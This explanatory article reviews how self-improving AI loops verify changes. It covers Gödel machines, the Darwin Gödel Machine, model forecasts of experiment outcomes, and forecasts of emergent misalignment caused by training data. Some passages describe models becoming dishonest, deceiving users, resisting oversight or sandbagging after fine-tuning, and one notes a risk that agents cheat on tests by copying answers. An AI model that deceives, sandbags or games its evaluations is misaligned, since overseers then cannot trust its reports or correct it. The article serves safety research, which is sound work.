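# Outcome verification in AI self-training and recursive improvement loops

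## How a self-improving system decides which changes to keep

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. Something outside the change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, has to define "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator. If the improved system then makes the next change, the process becomes a recursive improvement loop. Such loops were theoretical for decades, but parts of them are now ordinary engineering because language models can criticise their own output, train on text they wrote and edit the software around them.

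### Changing the weights or changing the harness

Some self-improving systems change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They rely on self-training, which means training a model on data, labels or rewards that it or a sibling model produced. The standard recipe comes from a method called STaR. A model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The system keeps only the reasoning that ends in a correct answer, trains the model on it, and repeats the process. This filter is imperfect because a lucky guess with bad reasoning also passes.

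A system can also be improved without retraining the model by changing its harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory and control code that let the model act as an agent over many steps. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A harness change adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to run the tests first. Self-training changes the rule that selects training examples, so that more of them show an agent correcting a missed test, and the next training run then alters the model's weights. A person can read and delete the prompt line, but can see the effect of the training examples only in how the new model behaves.

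Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise, and then reuse, the procedure that produces later changes. Their coding agent adjusts its selection rule by counting failures and proposing one new rule. It would qualify if it replaced that method with a search over several candidate rules and used the search from then on. Most published work is less ambitious. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of the papers they surveyed describe improving a system against a fixed, external evaluator.

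### One cycle in six steps

Pu and colleagues divide a cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, use almost the same four stages. "Evaluation" can mean reading a change or running it, however, and the difference matters enough to justify a finer division. With the untested patches as the example, a cycle looks like this:

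1. Propose. A model studies logs of failed attempts and writes a change, here the new prompt line.
2. Review. A model reads the change and states what it will do: the agent will solve more tasks, say, and lose none that it could solve before. This is a predictive review. Nobody has run the changed agent yet.
3. Accept. An acceptance rule decides whether the change replaces the incumbent, the version in use.
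4. Install. The change goes into the prompt, the code or the weights, and later rounds build on it.
5. Measure. A script runs the changed system on a set of tasks and records what happens. This outcome measurement also shows regressions, meaning tasks that the incumbent got right and the new version gets wrong.
6. Audit. A person checks a sample of changes, reviews or outcomes independently of the model's verdict.

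In this order, the system decides before it measures. A more careful loop measures first, running the candidate change in a sandbox and passing the score to the acceptance rule. But the rule can accept a change based on a predicted gain, such as "this edit will raise the solve rate by three points", as easily as on a measured one. If no measurement follows, a false acceptance (accepting a change that brings no real improvement or does harm) stays recorded as a success.

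A system can also replace only some of its real runs with predictions. Shah and Kathrotia describe Dream-RSI, which turns records of past runs into a simulator and screens candidates there before running them live. Another system, GUI-HARVEST, first checks whether an edit changes the one failed step as its author predicted, and only then runs the whole task. A real run can expose an overly optimistic prediction about a candidate that passed the screen, but an overly pessimistic prediction goes undetected because the system never runs the candidate it rejected.

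Human involvement also varies. A person may review every change, may audit outcomes and control deployment while an automatic signal selects the changes, or may not be involved at all. Chen and colleagues place almost all of the work they surveyed in the second group.

### The Gödel machine: proof before change

When may a system change itself? Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer: when it has proved that the change is useful. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design, with a name that refers to the logician Kurt Gödel and his self-referential formulas. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Axioms in the initial code describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. A typical choice is the expected sum of rewards r from the present time t to the end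 of the machine's life T, given the state s of the machine and the state Env of its environment:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. It stops when a proof arrives at a statement of this form:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, the proof searcher included.

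The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected utility of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now has higher expected utility therefore already takes the option of waiting into account. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rests on this point. Given the utility function and consistent axioms, the machine never makes a small improvement when waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility. The proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the edit takes, without working out the exact gain.

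The machine must forgo every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change. The machine can still use observation as well as deduction, since one of its instructions records the observed contents of its own memory as a theorem. Schmidhuber includes this because sometimes "the fastest way to determine the output of a program is to run it".

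### The Darwin Gödel Machine: test scores instead of proofs

Nobody can prove that a change to a system built on a large language model will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup but may confuse it in another. The paper replaces the proof with an experiment. Its system begins with one simple coding agent, a language model with a command-line tool and a file editor. Over 80 iterations, agents rewrite their own harness code while the model's weights stay fixed.

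Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score α (the share of tasks solved) and falls with the number n of working children it already has. Its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its probability of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any working children and 0.1 once it has four. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets about 0.05. Weak agents therefore keep a small chance of becoming parents, which the design intends.

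The program then gives a diagnosing model the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, its attempted patch, and the benchmark's private tests and results. According to the paper's main text, the parent analyses its own logs, but the appendix shows that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this in the experiments. The program prompts o1 to propose one general improvement, written as a feature request, rather than a fix for the particular task. The parent then implements the request in its own codebase to produce a child. Showing o1 the private tests creates a risk of cheating, since a child could contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of this.

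A feature request of this kind is a prediction that the feature will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates the child with staged tests and doesn't use the prediction as evidence, though it remains in the logs for later comparison with the score. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive.

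A child agent is kept if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. Only 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench kept that editing ability. An agent's score mainly affects whether it is chosen to produce children, and less promising versions remain available as starting points. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

On SWE-bench, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A variant that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7%, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. These results favour the archive, but chance may account for part of the gaps, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark covering several programming languages. The choice of tasks also affects the score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the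 search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Tasks whose scores decide which changes survive form a selection set, while a held-out set contains only tasks that nobody used to propose or select changes. The full Polyglot benchmark is not entirely held out, because it includes the 50 tasks that guided the search.

Testing changes by running them is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run of their system takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, and that a single 60-task test costs roughly $350. Predictive review is attractive in practice because a model can read a proposed change and predict its effect without running any of those tasks.

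Two features of the design limit what its results can establish. First, it assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself. Second, agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite even its proof searcher. Later designs try to improve how parents are chosen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search with a measure taken over an agent and its descendants, together called a clade. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a preprint also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

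### Ranking the signals

Proofs and benchmark scores are two of the signals that can tell a loop whether a change is good. Chen and colleagues rank four, from the most reliable to the least:

| Signal | Examples | What a favourable verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Sound by construction |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Reliable but incomplete: wrong code can pass the tests |
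| Learned judges | Reward models, language models that grade work | Limited by the judge's own competence, and open to gaming |
| The model's own confidence | Probability it assigns to an answer, agreement among its answers | Cheapest to obtain and easiest to game |

In the surveyed papers, the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement use signals ranked near the top. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. This caution is warranted because one person classified the papers, most of which date from 2026, and tasks with a proof checker differ from tasks without one in more than the signal. A strong signal also doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. Chen and colleagues cite work on code models whose success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward was a verifiable pass or fail.

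There is more direct evidence for the bottom of the ranking. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round raised it again. The models revised answers, not a system, so the study supports the ranking only by analogy.

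A predictive review is a learned judge's opinion about a run that has not happened, so it is a weaker basis for accepting a change than a benchmark score, which comes from execution feedback. It is weaker still if the model that proposed the change also reviews it, since a generator and an evaluator with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Self-improvement loops use these weaker signals because they cover more tasks. Proof checkers work for mathematics and some code, while a learned judge can be applied to any task.

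AI laboratories already use their models to build successors. Mint reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, completing most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI said the same month that it had an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

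## How well models predict whether a change will improve performance

When a loop accepts changes because a model predicts they will help, its progress depends on how often those predictions are right. In 2026 several groups, mostly in preprints, compared models' forecasts for machine-learning experiments with the actual results. The forecasts were well above chance. Models rank candidate changes more accurately than they estimate the size of a gain, and their forecasts can become less accurate as a loop moves away from the experiments that informed them.

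### Forecasting the score after one idea

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It uses eight tasks from MLE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions. Each task started from a working solution chosen to rank near the middle of the competition's leaderboard, so the score could move either way. A model proposed four ideas for changing the solution, implemented each one and trained the result. It then proposed two follow-up ideas for each of the four new solutions, making 12 in all. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this on every task, which gave 288 ideas. The analysis covers 269, because 19 had a failed run or lacked a usable prediction.

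Those three models, together with Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted the score each idea would produce. They saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code edit. The tasks use different metrics, so the researchers expressed each score change in σ, the standard deviation of the measured changes on that task, with positive values for improvements. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the predicted changes against the measured ones. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (every point on the line).

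| Model | R² | Slope of the line | Direction predicted correctly | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

A slope below 1 means that the predictions vary less than the outcomes they should track. When an idea really gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. But someone reading a review knows only the prediction, so they need the slope of outcome on prediction, which is R² divided by the slope in the table. Each additional 1σ of predicted gain went with only about 0.8σ of real gain for Opus 5.5 and 0.6σ for Kimi K3, so the forecasts were still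 too extreme to take at face value.

The last column of the table assumes that predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the square root of R². An idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above average then has an expected outcome r × z standard deviations above average. Among n candidates, the highest prediction and the highest outcome are expected to be the same number of standard deviations above their averages, so the idea with the highest prediction yields, on average, r times the gain of the best idea. For Opus 5.5, r is √0.49, or 0.70. With ten candidates, the best idea would average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the idea with the highest prediction about 1.08.

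Both gains are relative to the average idea, not the incumbent. If the average idea lowers the score by 1.2σ, the top-ranked idea will, on average, lower it too. The normal distribution is also a simplifying assumption, since most of the measured changes cluster near zero.

Pooling the tasks hides large differences between them. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. On the dog-breed task, Opus 5.5 predicted that a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's coefficients small, would lower performance by 1.29σ, but the change raised it by 1.00σ. The R² values are imprecise because each task had roughly 34 ideas, but the differences make it risky to assume that a reviewer will be as accurate on one task as on another.

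Noise in the outcomes may explain some of the errors. Many ideas changed the score by less than 0.25σ, and the direction of such a small change can depend on how the data was split into training and test sets. Every model's accuracy rose when the researchers excluded those ideas. They ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would have done. More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

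Bansal and colleagues also tested for self-preference, meaning whether models are more optimistic about their own ideas. For each idea, they compared the forecast of the model that proposed it with those of the other four models, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by 0.01σ on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. This suggests little self-preference, but a proposer and a reviewer with the same weights could still make the same mistakes.

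### Why 82% accuracy can leave half the approvals wrong

Half of the ideas in this dataset came from prompts that asked for a change that would worsen the score but still look like a good-faith proposal, so that the dataset would include outcomes in both directions. When the prompt asked for an improvement, Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%. When the prompt asked for a change that would worsen the score, 15% to 27% of the ideas raised it anyway. Across both kinds of prompt, about 43% of the ideas raised the score.

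A self-improvement loop asks a model only for changes that help, but many of its proposals may still do harm. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 70% of one model's proposals for training conventional language models made the result worse. The share of proposals that help, called the base rate, affects how likely an approved change is to be an improvement.

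Take 1,000 proposals and assume that:

- 20% of them help and the other 80% do harm;
- the reviewer is right 82% of the time on helpful and harmful proposals alike;
- the loop adopts whatever the reviewer approves, without a test.

The reviewer approves 164 of the 200 helpful proposals. It also approves 18% of the 800 harmful ones, which is 144. Of the 308 changes that the loop adopts, 164 help, or about 53%. In general, with accuracy a and base rate b, the helpful share of approved changes is

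ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The same reviewer's approvals would be right 82% of the time at a base rate of 50%, but only about 34% of the time at a base rate of 10%. At the 20% base rate, approvals from a reviewer with Kimi K3's 69% accuracy would be right 36% of the time.

The 20% is illustrative, and equal accuracy on helpful and harmful changes is a simplification. A stricter reviewer could approve fewer harmful changes but would reject more helpful ones. There is also reason to expect less than 82% in practice, because the dataset deliberately includes bad ideas, and good ideas are easier to tell from bad ones than from mediocre ones.

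### What records of past experiments add

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's predictions improve with experience of a task, which the models in Bansal and colleagues' study didn't have. The researchers assembled 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research environments, covering pretraining, later stages of training, and inference speed. Each record describes the setup, the change and the measured gain. The experiments took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours in total. A language model, Claude Opus 5 by default, read a selection of the records in its prompt and predicted the gains from changes whose results it hadn't seen.

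The main measure was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and real rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Records from the same environment raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774 across five environments. Records from other environments helped less, raising it from 0.628 to 0.729 across five pretraining setups.

In one of these setups, access to records mattered more than the choice of model. Thirteen language models scored between −0.362 and 0.621 without records and between 0.638 and 0.896 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added only 0.04 to its score, while giving it records at the lowest effort raised its score to 0.892.

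Records of past changes can mislead when the starting point differs. The training recipe of Nanochat, a small open language model, already used an optimiser called Muon. A statistical method that averages the results of similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would help, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant instead made Nanochat worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Opus 5, given no records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

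In a self-improving loop, every accepted change alters the starting point for the next, which can make it harder to predict whether a change will help. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, measured this effect in public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning results. They built 366 pairs of changes with known outcomes and asked a judge model which change in each pair was better. The judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and its verdict counted only if both answers agreed. At the start of a run, 82.8% of its verdicts were correct. Once three or more successful changes had accumulated, only 56.9% were correct, although the judge reached a verdict on more of the pairs (85%, up from 76% at the start).

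Accuracy on the late pairs returned to 83.5% when the judge saw only the past attempts most similar to the candidates, each with its outcome. With the complete history, it reached only 70.8%. This remedy requires accurate records of what earlier changes did, which a loop that skips outcome measurement doesn't have.

### Models trained to forecast experiments

Researchers can also train models on logs. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 MLE-bench tasks. Given a program, a summary of the data, the installed packages and the time limit, the model predicts the terminal output, including any error message, the training log and the validation score.

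MLE-World's predicted terminal output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs written for tasks in its training data, compared with 41.1% for the best model that worked from a prompt alone. A language model judged the matches, and its judgements agreed with human labels in 96.7% of cases. Some of this success comes from familiarity with the tasks. MLE-World predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs, but copying the score of the most similar logged program did so for 55.6%. On three tasks absent from its training data, MLE-World's match rate for terminal output fell to 53.3%, still ahead of the best prompted model at 42.1%.

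A tolerance of 5% is also wide for deciding whether to keep a change. In the logs that Ji and Ding examined, the average gain from a helpful change shrank from 3.6% early in a run to 0.3% later. A forecast accurate enough to identify a program that will crash or perform badly can still be too imprecise to predict such small gains reliably.

Another approach is to start a training run and forecast the rest of it from the early results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 682 real training runs. The task was to predict eight later points on each run's curve from the first 20% of the run and its settings, description and code. The skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On pretraining runs, whose loss curves are smooth, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, little better than the 0.66 of the best curve-fitting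 method, which did not use the settings, description or code. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the comparison scored 0.13.

The researchers also fine-tuned small models, called TeaReader, on past runs. A version with 9 billion parameters scored 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning, matching the best general-purpose model. On reinforcement learning, it did worse than repeating the last value, and more training data lowered its score further. Adding three related runs to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, cut its error on loss curves by 39%. Wang and colleagues also found that related runs helped.

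In an experiment that comes close to a predictive review, Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model 72 times, varying the learning rate, the schedule, the random seed and whether the code froze the model's embeddings (its numerical representations of words) from step 150. Forecasters saw only the part of the training curve before the freeze, so they had to predict the freeze's effect from a description of it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both identified the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in the freeze. GPT-5.6 Sol also closely predicted how much the freeze hurt performance, at 0.098 against a measured 0.116. All 36 pairs test the same code change under different conditions, so this accuracy may not extend to other changes.

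Failures were harder to foresee. At 2% of a run's budget before it failed, the best language models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run about 73% of the time. When the researchers allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, no general-purpose monitor caught as many as half of the failures in advance.

### Research taste is more than forecasting

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a broader skill, experimental research taste, which includes both choosing experiments and learning from their results. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements and runs them. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks gets 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning that it needed less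 than half as much computation as the baseline to reach a comparable score, although the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

Models improved more slowly at forecasting the results of experiments than at running them. The researchers asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. After re-running 24 experiments nine times each, the researchers estimated that no forecaster could avoid an error of at least 0.211. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and the error was falling by only about 0.05 a year. By contrast, the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled roughly every three months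 since December 2025. Models apparently became better experimenters mostly for reasons other than better forecasting.

The models were particularly weak at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

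In another test, the researchers withheld the scoring function and validation data on four of the tasks, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both suggest that much of the models' performance depends on measured outcomes.

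### Choosing what to run, or replacing the run

The case for using predictions to choose experiments is strong. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten repeated runs each. At each step, an agent generated 15 candidate changes, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The researchers chose comparisons because models had forecast absolute results unreliably in early trials.

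Selecting candidates by a model's predictions instead of at random raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before selecting, within the same time limit, raised it to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the best on validation gave 0.748, but the extra runs did not count toward the agent's time limit. Prediction alone achieved about 40% of that gain over random selection, and prediction with pilots about 70%. Both versions matched the ordinary agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

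Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from records. When a model chose three of 16 candidates, its shortfall from the best candidate's gain was 58% smaller with records from the same environment than without them. Both studies still judged changes by their measured scores, so a wrong forecast could waste a run or cause a good idea to be skipped, but could not by itself cause a false acceptance.

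Cost is a powerful argument for predicting gains instead of running experiments to measure them. Lin and colleagues wanted to train a model to propose better changes to language models, using reinforcement learning with each proposal's gain as the reward. They estimated that measuring 25,600 proposals would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol predict the gains, starting from 100 real experimental records. GPT-6 Sol scored about 24,600 proposals over the main training run, and the whole project used 200 real experiments and cost about $56,100.

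The savings came with a risk, because training rewards whatever the predictor rates highly, including proposals it overrates, so the proposals drift towards its mistakes. When Lin and colleagues left the 100 records unchanged, the predictor ordered pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but 37% by the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the predictor predicted a clear gain from an optimiser change for Nanochat that made performance worse, and the share of Nanochat proposals containing that change grew from 30% to 79%.

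The researchers countered the drift by periodically running the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adding the results to the predictor's records. Accuracy was then still 61% at the end of training, and the share of proposals with the faulty optimiser change fell to 8%. Running randomly selected proposals instead worked less well. The trained model's proposals were much better on average, but 39% of those for conventional language models still did harm when run. The predictions were therefore good enough to train the proposer, but not to decide which of its proposals to adopt.

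Ko and colleagues set a similar limit on when a prediction can replace a run. Their agent uses MLE-World's prediction instead of running a program when the model is confident, which cut the time spent on real execution by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality. But the agent always runs a program that the model predicts will be a new best, however confident the model is, because the final submission must come from a program with a measured score. One version of the search also gives extra weight to uncertain candidates, so that a good program with a low predicted score still has a chance to run. In a test that varied only this weighting, the agent's average leaderboard percentile was 45.4 with it and 38.6 without it.

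## How well models predict the side effects of training data

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted a single quantity specified in advance, a model's score on a knowledge test after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). They used properties of the dataset and measurements from a 100-step trial run, and 95.1% of their predictions were within three percentage points of the real score.

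Training examples on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. A reviewer predicting a dataset's side effects therefore has to work out which behaviours will change, including ones nobody asked about. Some of the 2026 studies make this easier by naming the behaviour in advance, while others ask for an open-ended list of expected changes.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on data with a narrow flaw makes a model act broadly against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving users or resisting oversight.

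Later cases showed that even harmless-looking data can have side effects. Models trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were the 19th century, and models trained on number sequences written by another model picked up its hidden preferences. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists these cases and, citing Anthropic, reports that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, a problem found only after deployment.

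Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains, the model picks up an intent or context that the data implies, or the training process itself is responsible. An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's internal activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero.

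*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A reviewer who reads training data only for meaning will miss effects that come from superficial properties such as length.

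In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Predicting the side effects of training data may therefore require information about the model as well as the dataset.

### Forecasting a named failure

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each asking for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including deception, sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above accuracy) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

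Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one subtle flaw in one field, such as finance answers that give exact predictions without admitting uncertainty. The researchers kept only answers that an AI safety monitor did not flag. The other datasets are harmless questions and answers, or samples from two public training datasets, some with flawed examples mixed in.

To find the true outcomes, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one misaligned option. They asked each question 20 times. A failure counts as having emerged if the model picks the misaligned option significantly more often than before, and if the increase also exceeds a floor:

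τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that six harmless datasets caused in the same model, and K is a multiplier that keeps the average false positive rate at or below 5%. The floor is needed because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's answers slightly.

The forecaster combines four signals, all available before training on the new dataset:

- how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
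- how coherently the dataset encourages the failure, which a model scores from a report that GPT-5 writes after sampling the data;
- how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour, taken as its highest coherence score for any of the failures;
- how often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression fitted to 2,336 past outcomes turns these signals into a probability. It relies almost entirely on the breadth score, so the forecast mostly reflects how corrupting a dataset is overall, and much less which failure it will cause.

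The test used 426 questions about unseen datasets and five models stronger than any in the forecaster's training data. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the four-signal forecaster scored 0.801. Frontier models given only a prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65, an open model fine-tuned on the task scored 0.682, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. The four-signal forecaster also beat models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

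When Chen, Lee and colleagues gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, scoring 0.785, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Most of the ranking ability therefore comes from the signals, while the regression makes the probabilities accurate enough to use.

The four-signal forecaster still made many errors despite its AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, and forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.173. The four-signal forecaster reduced that error by less than a quarter.

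On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the model was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds of case and is given 1,000 cases, 220 of which will develop the failure. It would catch about 153 of the 220, miss 67, and raise about 236 false alarms. About six in ten of its warnings would be false, and about 11% of the cases it cleared would still develop the failure.

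Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, the forecaster estimated the risks of the current dataset, and a model with access to those estimates deleted the rows it judged responsible. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from the public training dataset UltraChat, all of which had passed content moderation. Training on the filtered data added the least misalignment to all four models in the multiple-choice test, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. The results were mixed when compared with randomly deleting the same number of rows.

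The advantage was also unclear in open-ended conversations. In audits of GPT-4.1 with a tool called Petri, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter and by 0.13 with no filtering, but the error bars overlapped. The forecaster was trained on multiple-choice outcomes, which may not carry over to open-ended conversations. The evidence also covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the forecaster predicts only the 16 failures on its list.

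### Simulating the effect of training

Instead of asking a model to read the data and give an opinion, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the untrained model's own activations to imitate the effect of training. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on each training example and record its hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model) at the last token, in every layer.
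2. Average these hidden states over the examples, which gives one "signature" h for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add a multiple of the signature to its activations a as it answers: ã = a + αh. The coefficient α sets the strength.
4. Count how often the behaviour appears in the answers. That share is the prediction.

The method never changes the model's weights. The researchers tested it on datasets designed to instil a preference for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had already removed any example that seemed related to the preference. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the four biases. The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour.

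| Behaviour | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Prefers the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Prefers Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Prefers New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Unsafe answers, after training on harmless instructions | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |

The method predicted that the preference for Reagan would rise, but not that it would become nearly universal. It also predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but training almost eliminated it. Wang, Xu and colleagues call this an anomaly and do not explain it.

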